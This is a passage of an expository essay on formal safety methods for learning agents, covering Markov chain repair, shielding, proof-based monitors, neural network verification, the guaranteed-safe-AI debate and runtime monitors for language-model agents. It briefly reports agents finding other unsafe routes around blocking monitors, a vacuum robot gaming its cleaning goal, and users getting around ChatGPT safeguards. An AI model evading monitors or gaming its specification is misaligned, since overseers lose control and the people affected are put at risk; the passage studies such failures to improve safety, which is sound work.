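The group then turned to reinforcement learning. Pathak, Pulina and colleagues (2013), in *Ensuring safety of policies learned by reinforcement*, worked with a humanoid robot, the iCub, that had to reach for objects close to obstacles. It learned in a simulator, where its mistakes could do no damage, and the group wanted to show that collisions were unlikely before using the policy on the real robot. Pathak, Metta and colleagues, in *Verification of Agents learning through Reinforcement*, describe the procedure for a simulated air hockey player:

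1. The robot learns a policy that gives each action a probability in each state.
2. The researchers combine the policy with results from the simulator to build a Markov chain, a model in which each state has fixed probabilities of leading to other states.
3. A probabilistic model checker calculates how likely the chain is to reach an unsafe state.
4. If the risk is too high, another program produces a counterexample, which here means a set of paths that lead to unsafe states.
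5. A repair program makes the policy less likely to follow those paths, and the check runs again until the risk is below the limit.

Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues, in *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models* (2015), illustrate a closely related repair method with a robot and an object that move between two places. The robot catches the object when both are in the same place, and a catch at place 2 is dangerous. At each step the object is equally likely to be in either place next. Before the repair the same is true of the robot, so the risk of a dangerous catch is 1/2. The repair raises the probability that the robot stays at place 1 from 0.5 to 0.7. This lowers the risk to 1/3 if the robot starts at place 1 and the object at place 2, and to 4/9 if they start the other way round.

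The general rule is to make dangerous next states less likely. Let p(s′) be the risk of eventually reaching danger from state s′, and P(s, s′) the probability of moving from s to s′. A repair replaces P with new probabilities P̂ such that, summing over all next states s′,

Σ P̂(s, s′) · p(s′) < Σ P(s, s′) · p(s′)

Pathak and colleagues proved that each such change lowers the risk from at least one state and raises it from none. They credit earlier work on repairing Markov chains but report that its algebraic method fails even on very small systems.

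Spears had included repair in her cycle without giving a method, and the Genoa group supplied one. Their repairs give a different kind of guarantee from her rules. The 2015 method changes only the transition probabilities and never reduces a possible transition's probability to zero. In the example, the robot can shift each of its probabilities by at most 0.4, and the lowest risk it can reach is 1/10. An invariance property requires that the dangerous event never happen. Spears's deletions can achieve this because they remove behaviours altogether, but this kind of repair can't if the event was possible to begin with.

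### Shielding as a game against the environment

A shield checks actions while the learner is running. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute the shield from two finite-state automata before learning begins. One represents the safety property, and the other is a simplified model of how the environment can respond to the learner's actions. The model can leave out most details, but it must allow for everything that could happen to the quantities used in the property.

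Together, the automata define a game between the learner's side and the environment. In each turn the environment chooses what happens next, within the limits of the model, and the learner's side then chooses an action. It loses if it ever breaks the rule. A program works backwards from the losing states. It marks a state as lost if the environment can make a move there after which every available action leads to a lost state, and it continues until there are no more states to mark. Call the set of remaining states W. In game state g, after the environment's move l, the shield allows an action a exactly when

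δ(g, l, a) ∈ W

where δ gives the next state of the game.

For example, suppose a water tank holds up to 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out every second whether the valve is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds each time it switches.

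When the level is 95 litres, the shield keeps the valve closed. Opening it would cause no immediate problem, but it would then have to stay open for three seconds, in which 6 litres could flow in and none flow out, and the tank would overflow. At 93 litres the worst case is 99, so the shield lets the valve open. It also prevents the valve from closing when the level is below 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain away before the valve can open again. The full game has 602 states, and the shield took less than a second to compute.

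The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the learner's choice when it is unsafe. A learner whose choices are replaced may keep choosing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block on a map of 480 by 480 pixels. A neural network with three hidden layers chose among eight headings. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were less than 60 pixels from a wall, and computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the run.

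Shields of this kind can enforce any rule whose violation would become certain after a finite number of steps. This includes every invariance property and more complicated rules like the one about the valve, but not response properties such as Spears's P2, which requires the lander to receive data eventually after rover F delivers. The lander could still receive data later no matter how long it has failed to, so the shield never has to step in. A shield could enforce a version with a deadline, such as requiring the lander to receive data within ten steps.

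Alshiekh and colleagues do not cite Spears, under any of her names, among their 24 references. They credit the idea of a shield to a 2015 paper by Bloem, Könighofer and others, which proposed attaching one to a system to enforce safety properties at run time. Their paper therefore resembles Spears's but does not appear to derive from it. Part of the resemblance comes from a shared background, since both papers take their temporal logic from Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli and use established methods for turning logical formulas into automata.

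### From a proof about a car to a learner

Shields computed in this way need a finite model, while real cars move continuously. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), start instead from a proof about equations of motion. In their example, a car follows another and must not hit it. The follower may always drop back. It may close the gap only if

d + vT − BT²/2 − (v − BT)²/(2A) ≥ 0

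Here d is the gap and v is its rate of change, which is negative when the cars are getting closer. T is the longest time until the next decision, B is the relative acceleration when the follower closes the gap, and A is the relative acceleration when it drops back. The first three terms give the gap after T seconds of closing in. The last term is how much more the gap would shrink before the follower stopped approaching. With v = −2, T = 1, B = 1 and A = 2, the follower is allowed to close in at a gap of 10, where the expression equals 5.25, but not at a gap of 4, where it equals −0.75.

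A theorem prover called KeYmaera X checks the proof that a car following these rules never collides. Another tool, ModelPlex, then produces two tests that run while the car drives:

- The controller monitor tests whether the proof allows an action.
- The model monitor tests whether the car's last movement fitted the equations.

The learner can choose only from the allowed actions as long as the movements fit the model assumed in the proof. If a movement does not fit, the proof no longer applies and the learner may choose any action.

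Fulton and Platzer proved that a learner restricted in this way explores safely if the model is accurate. To test this, they trained a policy with the monitors for 100,000 steps and started it from 12,848 positions in which a crash was avoidable. It never crashed, whereas a policy trained without the monitors crashed from 10,492 of them. In another experiment, they added a disturbance, absent from the model, that moved the car by two units with a probability of 5 per cent. The policy trained with monitors then crashed from 5 positions, compared with 10,561 for the other policy. The guarantee did not cover this case because the model was slightly wrong, but the monitors were clearly still useful.

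Fulton and Platzer do not cite Spears. They credit the monitors to earlier work by Stefan Mitsch and Platzer, and use a 2015 survey by Javier García and Fernando Fernández to compare their method with other kinds of safe reinforcement learning. They call their method the first approach toward provably safe reinforcement learning, though Perkins and Barto had designed safe controllers more than a decade earlier. The Future of Life Institute helped fund the work, and its survey of research questions cites Spears's 2006 chapter, but that doesn't show that Fulton and Platzer knew about her.

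### The methods compared

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes shielding and verification as the two main ways of giving learned policies formal safety guarantees. Spears's method is a form of verification, because the agent checks its new plan before following it. The table compares her approach with the later ones.

| Idea | Spears | Pathak and colleagues | Alshiekh and colleagues | Fulton and Platzer |
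|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying before fielding | Checks the plan | Check the learned policy | Compute a shield from a property and a model | Prove a set of actions safe for a model |
| Restricting learning to safe changes | Proves some kinds of change safe | No restriction | Restrict actions, not changes to the policy | Restrict actions while the model fits |
| Rechecking only what changed | Incremental reverification | Full check after repairs | No recheck when the policy changes | No recheck when the policy changes |
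| Repairing from counterexamples | Planned, without a method | Change the policy's probabilities | Replace unsafe actions instead | No repair |
| Covering several agents | Several agents can learn | One learned policy | One learner, sometimes with a moving opponent | One learner following another car |

The biggest difference is that Spears verifies the agent's plan, while shields and monitors restrict what the agent can do and leave its policy unverified. Spears's proof can therefore become out of date whenever the agent learns. With a shield or monitor, the policy can change completely without affecting the guarantee, so these methods have no equivalent of incremental reverification. They do need a new shield or proof if the rules change or if the environment behaves in ways the model does not allow.

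*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), which Platzer co-wrote, partly addresses this weakness by basing shields on proofs with adjustable parameters, so that one proof can cover a range of conditions. As with Spears's safe machine learning operators, a proof made in advance covers later changes. However, these are changes to what the agent knows about its surroundings, whereas her operators change its plan.

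A 2015 method by Min Wen, Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu, which Alshiekh and colleagues discuss as earlier work, is closer to Spears's operators. It starts with a strategy that is proved safe but allows several actions, then uses reinforcement learning to narrow the choice and improve performance. Spears had shown in 2000 that narrowing a plan preserves every property. The principle is simple enough that others could have found it independently.

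None of these three methods has a close counterpart to rechecking only the affected part of a plan. Pathak and colleagues also wanted to spend less time on model checking, but they did so by making several repairs before each full check. Their method uses the results of the previous check to decide what to change, while Spears used the old result to decide what to leave out of the next search. Repair is still an active subject, as *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) shows.

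Spears's joint plan lets her check rules about what a whole team of agents does, even when more than one of them is learning. In the shielding experiments, the robot's opponent was part of the environment and followed a fixed route. Ingy Elsayed-Aly and colleagues later extended shielding to multi-agent reinforcement learning, a setting closer to that of Spears's rovers.

Another recent change is that some shields offer weaker guarantees. The original shields prevent every violation that could occur in the model, but this can be impossible when every available action carries some risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) concerns shields with probabilistic guarantees for Markov decision processes (MDPs), the usual mathematical model for reinforcement learning. Such guarantees make shielding more like the Genoa group's approach, which always aimed to keep risk below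 a limit, and less like Spears's strict rules.

### Whether the remaining plan is a good one

In footnote 8 of her 2000 paper, published under the name Gordon, Spears considers something like a simple shield, a run-time check that enforces a ban on an action. She objects that there would be "no assurance" that the plan is good without the action. For instance, an evolutionary algorithm might have chosen the plan because it worked well with that action, and the plan could be useless once the action was blocked. She also considers removing the action from the agent's repertoire, but points out that the agent might need it later if the situation or the rules changed.

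Shielding addresses this by applying the check while the agent learns. The agent's rewards come from acting with unsafe actions blocked, so it can look for the best way to act under that restriction. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes both shielding and Fulton and Platzer's method as optimising for reward while exploring safely.

Alshiekh and colleagues also argue mathematically that the environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process for the learner. Any learning algorithm guaranteed to find an optimal policy in an ordinary Markov decision process will therefore find one in the combined process too. The learner needs access to the shield's state as well as the environment's, and the rule for replacing unsafe actions must stay fixed. The shield blocks an action only if, under the model, that action could lead to a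 violation, and it always leaves at least one action available.

This answers the footnote well in principle, but an optimal policy under a shield is only the best one the shield allows, and it may still be poor. A crude model of the surroundings can also make the shield block safe actions. And a learner may take a long time to find the best policy, or never find it. In one shielding experiment, a robot had to visit two regions of a grid while avoiding a moving opponent. It found the optimal route only when it could offer the shield three actions in order of preference and received no penalty for unsafe ones. In the other shielded versions, it learned a worse route.

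Fulton and Platzer's results show the problem more clearly. Their monitored policy never crashed in the accurately modelled environment, but it dropped so far back that it lost the car in front in runs from 12,375 of the 12,848 starting positions. It followed at a steady distance from only the other 473. Dropping back is always safe, so a policy that does little else passes every check. The policy trained without monitors did worse overall, with 72 steady outcomes, but it lost the car in front from only 2,284 positions because it usually crashed. The paper's text reports fewer cases of falling behind with the monitors, but its table shows more.

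Spears's method does not guarantee a good plan either. A safe deletion can remove an agent's most useful action, such as her lander's transmissions to Earth. The method's advantage is that the restriction becomes part of the plan before the agent follows it, so the agent could first test the new plan's performance in simulation, although her safety proofs do not require this.

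## Whether automaton-based guarantees scale to neural networks

Spears could prove properties of her agents because their plans were small and written out in full. Many learning agents now choose their actions with neural networks, and four problems make similar guarantees harder. As agents are added to a team, their joint states quickly become too numerous to search. A network has no separate transitions for a learner to delete. A proof holds only if its model of the world is right, and nobody has stated "harm" as a precise rule.

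### Too many joint states

The two rovers and the lander have only 12 joint states, but ten agents with ten states each have ten billion. Incremental reverification helps only when a change affects a small part of this space. Spears, writing as Gordon, reported that researchers had already checked a system with 10¹²⁰ states with techniques that shrink the search. She added that many worked only for certain systems, few were fully automatic, and none was designed for rechecking a plan after learning.

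Abstraction shrinks the search by leaving out detail. Rule P1 forbids rover I to deliver while the lander transmits, and does not involve rover F. A checker could therefore ignore F's plan and assume that F may do anything at any time, which leaves 2 × 3 = 6 joint states. If P1 holds in this simpler model, it also holds for the real team, because the model includes everything the real team can do. However, the checker may raise false alarms, because a violation in the model might depend on F doing something its real plan rules out. For ten agents with ten states each, checking a rule about two of them might need only 100 joint states.

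Compositional verification proves something about each part of a system and then combines the results. For example, one proof might show that rover I always sends a signal before it delivers, and another that the lander never transmits between the signal and the end of the delivery. Together they establish P1 without a joint plan. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) recommend this approach but point out that some AI components have no specification of their own. For example, it is hard to say exactly what a network that recognises pedestrians must do to be correct. They describe methods that automatically divide a system into parts and infer what each part must guarantee to the others. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also includes compositional verification, starting with the hardware.

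Both techniques work best when agents affect each other only slightly, because a checker can leave out very little if every agent's next move depends on all the others.

### A network has no transitions to delete

Deleting or narrowing a transition is safe because it cannot add a behaviour. Training a neural network can add behaviours, because each weight affects the output for many inputs. Suppose a controller transmits whenever wa + b is above zero, where a and b are sensor readings and w is a weight. Raising w from 1 to 1.1 makes it transmit at a = 1 and b = −1.05, where it used to stay silent. The same change makes it stay silent at a = −1 and b = 1.05, where it used to transmit. Adjusting one weight can therefore both add and remove behaviours, and a training step can adjust every weight in the network.

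Spears's theorems about safe operators do not carry over to neural networks. Even blocking one of a network's actions differs from narrowing a plan, because the network may then take its second choice, which it might never have taken in that situation before.

Researchers can instead verify the network directly. A neural network verifier tries to prove that the output obeys a rule for every input in a given range, even if there are infinitely many. The usual method, branch and bound, starts by calculating a cautious lower limit on the margin by which the output obeys the rule. If this limit is zero or more, the rule holds. Otherwise the verifier splits the problem into cases. Many networks use units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero, so the verifier can pick a unit, treat the two possibilities separately and calculate a tighter limit for each. Splitting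 every unit would give an exact answer, but 300 units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Good verifiers avoid most of these cases by choosing carefully which units to split.

An annual competition measures progress. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. Solving a problem means either proving the property or finding a counterexample. The winner's results on four groups of problems show how much the difficulty varies:

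| Networks | Parameters | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Rules about the output over ranges of five inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | A safe system stays safe, from any state in a bounded region | 12 of 12 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changing an image's pixels within set limits does not change its label | 18 of 18 |
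| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 does not change the label | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but each of its properties concerns variations on a single image. The safety certificates are closest to Spears's invariance properties because they cover every state in a region and what happens next, but those networks are tiny. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, were the hardest for the winner, even though the competition used very small ones. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the organisers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so that benchmark would rarely expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other problems.

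*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether a much larger transformer, the 124-million-parameter language model GPT-2, still predicts the same next token, or piece of text, when the numbers representing its input change slightly. The method relies on a safety multiplier. Raising it from 1.5 to 2 eliminated the false guarantees that the researchers had found, but also cut the main success rate from 54 to 40 per cent. Because the multiplier was chosen by experiment, the results are good evidence of stability but not a proof. The property tested is also far narrower than a rule about what an agent may do.

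*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) addresses the separate problem of rechecking a network after each change. Its tool, IVAN, starts the new proof from the old proof's tree of cases, dropping the splits that helped little and prioritizing those that helped most. In a small worked example, this cut the number of limits the verifier had to calculate from nine to three. The new network must have the same architecture as the old one, but any of its weights may change.

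Most of the tests used networks of 300 to 9,508 neurons whose weights had been rounded to lower precision. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as a fresh check for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for collision-avoidance networks. In the best case, the time fell from 75.54 seconds to 1.73, a 43-fold speedup. These gains are useful but far smaller than the half-billion-fold speedup in Spears's most favourable comparison. They also shrink as the changes to the weights grow. When Ugare and colleagues randomly changed every weight by 2 per cent, IVAN saved time on all five networks they tried. At 10 per cent, it was slower than a fresh check on four of them.

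Ugare and colleagues also proved a result that resembles Spears's safe operators, except that it limits the size of a change instead of its kind. Suppose an update alters only the last layer of the network, and call the size of the change δ. The old proof still works if

δ ≤ m / (c · η)

Here m is the margin by which the old proof succeeded, c is the size of the property's coefficients, and η is the largest combined signal that can enter the last layer. With m = 2, c = 1 and η = 10, any change up to 0.2 is safe. This answers part of the objection, but ordinary training changes the earlier layers too. IVAN resembles Spears's work, but the paper doesn't cite her and relates IVAN to incremental methods for ordinary software, so no influence is documented. A later paper, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), cites IVAN and continues the work.

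### When the model or the rule is wrong

Russell and colleagues describe verifying an agent as proving that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A verified agent can therefore still do harm if the assumptions are false or the requirements fail to capture what people want.

In Spears's 2000 paper, ψ consists of rules such as P1 and P2. Her assumptions, φ, include these:

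- The surroundings change gradually, so the agents have time to adapt and recheck.
- The agents take one learning step at a time.
- Each agent can observe the actions its plan depends on, or the other agents report them.
- All the agents act and change state in step with one another.

The proof, though still mathematically correct, no longer applies if any of its assumptions fails. If two agents learn at the same time, each new plan may pass a check against the other's old plan, while the two new plans together break a rule. Agents can also misread each other's actions. Suppose dust hides rover I from the lander, which mistakes a delivery for a collection. The lander then leaves TRANSMITTING when its plan requires it to stay, and the team may enter a joint state that the checker never examined.

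The requirements can be inadequate even if every assumption is true. P2 requires the lander to receive data eventually if rover F delivers, so a team in which F never delivers anything satisfies it. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can repeatedly empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt. They point out that nobody can verify the specification itself, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to check it against.

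These failures need different remedies. A monitor like the one Fulton and Platzer used can detect when the world departs from the model, but not when a rule is badly chosen, because the agent is then doing exactly what the rule allows.

Dalrymple and colleagues address false assumptions by building uncertainty into the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this guarantee is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but only about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a set of possible human actions and requiring the safety rule to hold for all of them.

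*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a model a verifier can analyse, and measure and correct its errors as they act. Unlike Spears's agents, these would not need a model written in advance. The proposal is still a research agenda, although the paper points to early results on some of its parts.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest addressing harm with narrower rules for particular settings, as Spears did, or with rules for the system as a whole. Engineers can require a car not to hit anyone even if they can't define correct pedestrian recognition. They can also choose cautious rules that forbid some harmless actions. However, a simple substitute for harm may stop matching actual harm once a capable system optimises for it (Goodhart's law). Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal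 statement of what a system should do. This is a fair defence of verification against its rivals, but it doesn't make the rules easier to write.

They also rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide. Spears's model checker would reach level 9, because it proves that a violation is impossible within the model. Her rules would reach level 3, which covers handwritten rules for limited properties.

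### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has 17 authors, including Russell and Tegmark, whose earlier agenda cited Spears. It calls for AI systems with three components: a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that gives a proof or a numerical limit on the risk. The paper argues that testing alone is not enough because testers can miss serious failures. ChatGPT was evaluated for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

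In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark says that artificial general intelligence should be illegal unless its developers can give quantitative safety bounds, as is the case for drugs. He also describes a way to avoid verifying a neural network. In a small example, researchers trained a network to add numbers, used an automated tool to turn what it had learned into a Python program, and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. Like Spears's plans, such a program has explicit steps that a verifier can analyse. The Singapore Consensus illustrates the method's limits with a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that reproduces how she recognises her mother.

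Andrew Dickson takes the opposite view in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, engineers could not collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that one biological proposal would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He welcomes using AI to write verified software, but does not think it can replace other work on AI safety. He also thinks that developing such software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

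Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model need not describe everything, and that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, written down or not. They add that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, accurate models of the world must be possible. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker only needs to predict the world well enough for one plan to work, while a guarantee has to cover every plan that could cause harm. People might also be unable to inspect the AI's own model.

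The critics are more convincing about broad guarantees, such as a proof that a general-purpose assistant will never harm anyone, than about narrow ones. Dalrymple and colleagues count a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier tasks. A fixed list of forbidden sequences would not need a complete theory of biology, though it would miss dangerous sequences that nobody had listed.

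Another objection is mathematical. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any sound verification system has limits that more computing power cannot remove, because some cases contain more information than the system can handle. This rules out a verifier that can certify every safe case, but engineers can still design particular systems to be easy to verify, as Spears did.

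Verifying joint states and neural networks takes a great deal of computation and specialist work. AI could make this easier by writing computer-checkable proofs at low cost, but those proofs cannot show that a model matches the world or that a rule captures what people mean by harm. AI is already helping to build verification tools. Two people used Claude Code to write Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months.

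### Rules for language-model agents

Automata can also be useful even if no one verifies the network. A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software, such as to read a file or make a payment. Suppose an agent must log in before it reads customer data. An automaton with two states, "logged out" and "logged in", can follow the calls and block any attempt to read the data while the agent is logged out. The automaton's size depends on the rule, so it works equally well for a model of any size.

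*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of ways to specify, verify and enforce rules for LLM agents. It finds that monitoring an agent while it runs is the most mature way to enforce rules. In one study of a household agent, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65.37 per cent. But its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences, and a series of individually harmless calls can still cause harm.

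Blocking unsafe actions can leave an agent unable to do its job. Dantas and colleagues studied agents that carried out customer transactions. Monitors blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but the agents often found another unsafe route, and in most settings they completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. The study calls this loss of completed tasks the verifier tax. The result supports Spears's worry that blocking an action could make a plan useless.

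Writing the rules in a formal language is another weak point, because a monitor would enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one. When language models translated English instructions into a formal planning language, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations in one benchmark had the right meaning.

The evidence is still limited. Dantas and colleagues' review rates the study of AgentSpec, a system for enforcing rules on agents, as having a moderate risk of bias. The studies with this rating have not been independently replicated and cover only a narrow range of tests. The review gives seven of the field's nine main claims its lowest rating for certainty, and the estimate of the verifier tax comes from a single study.
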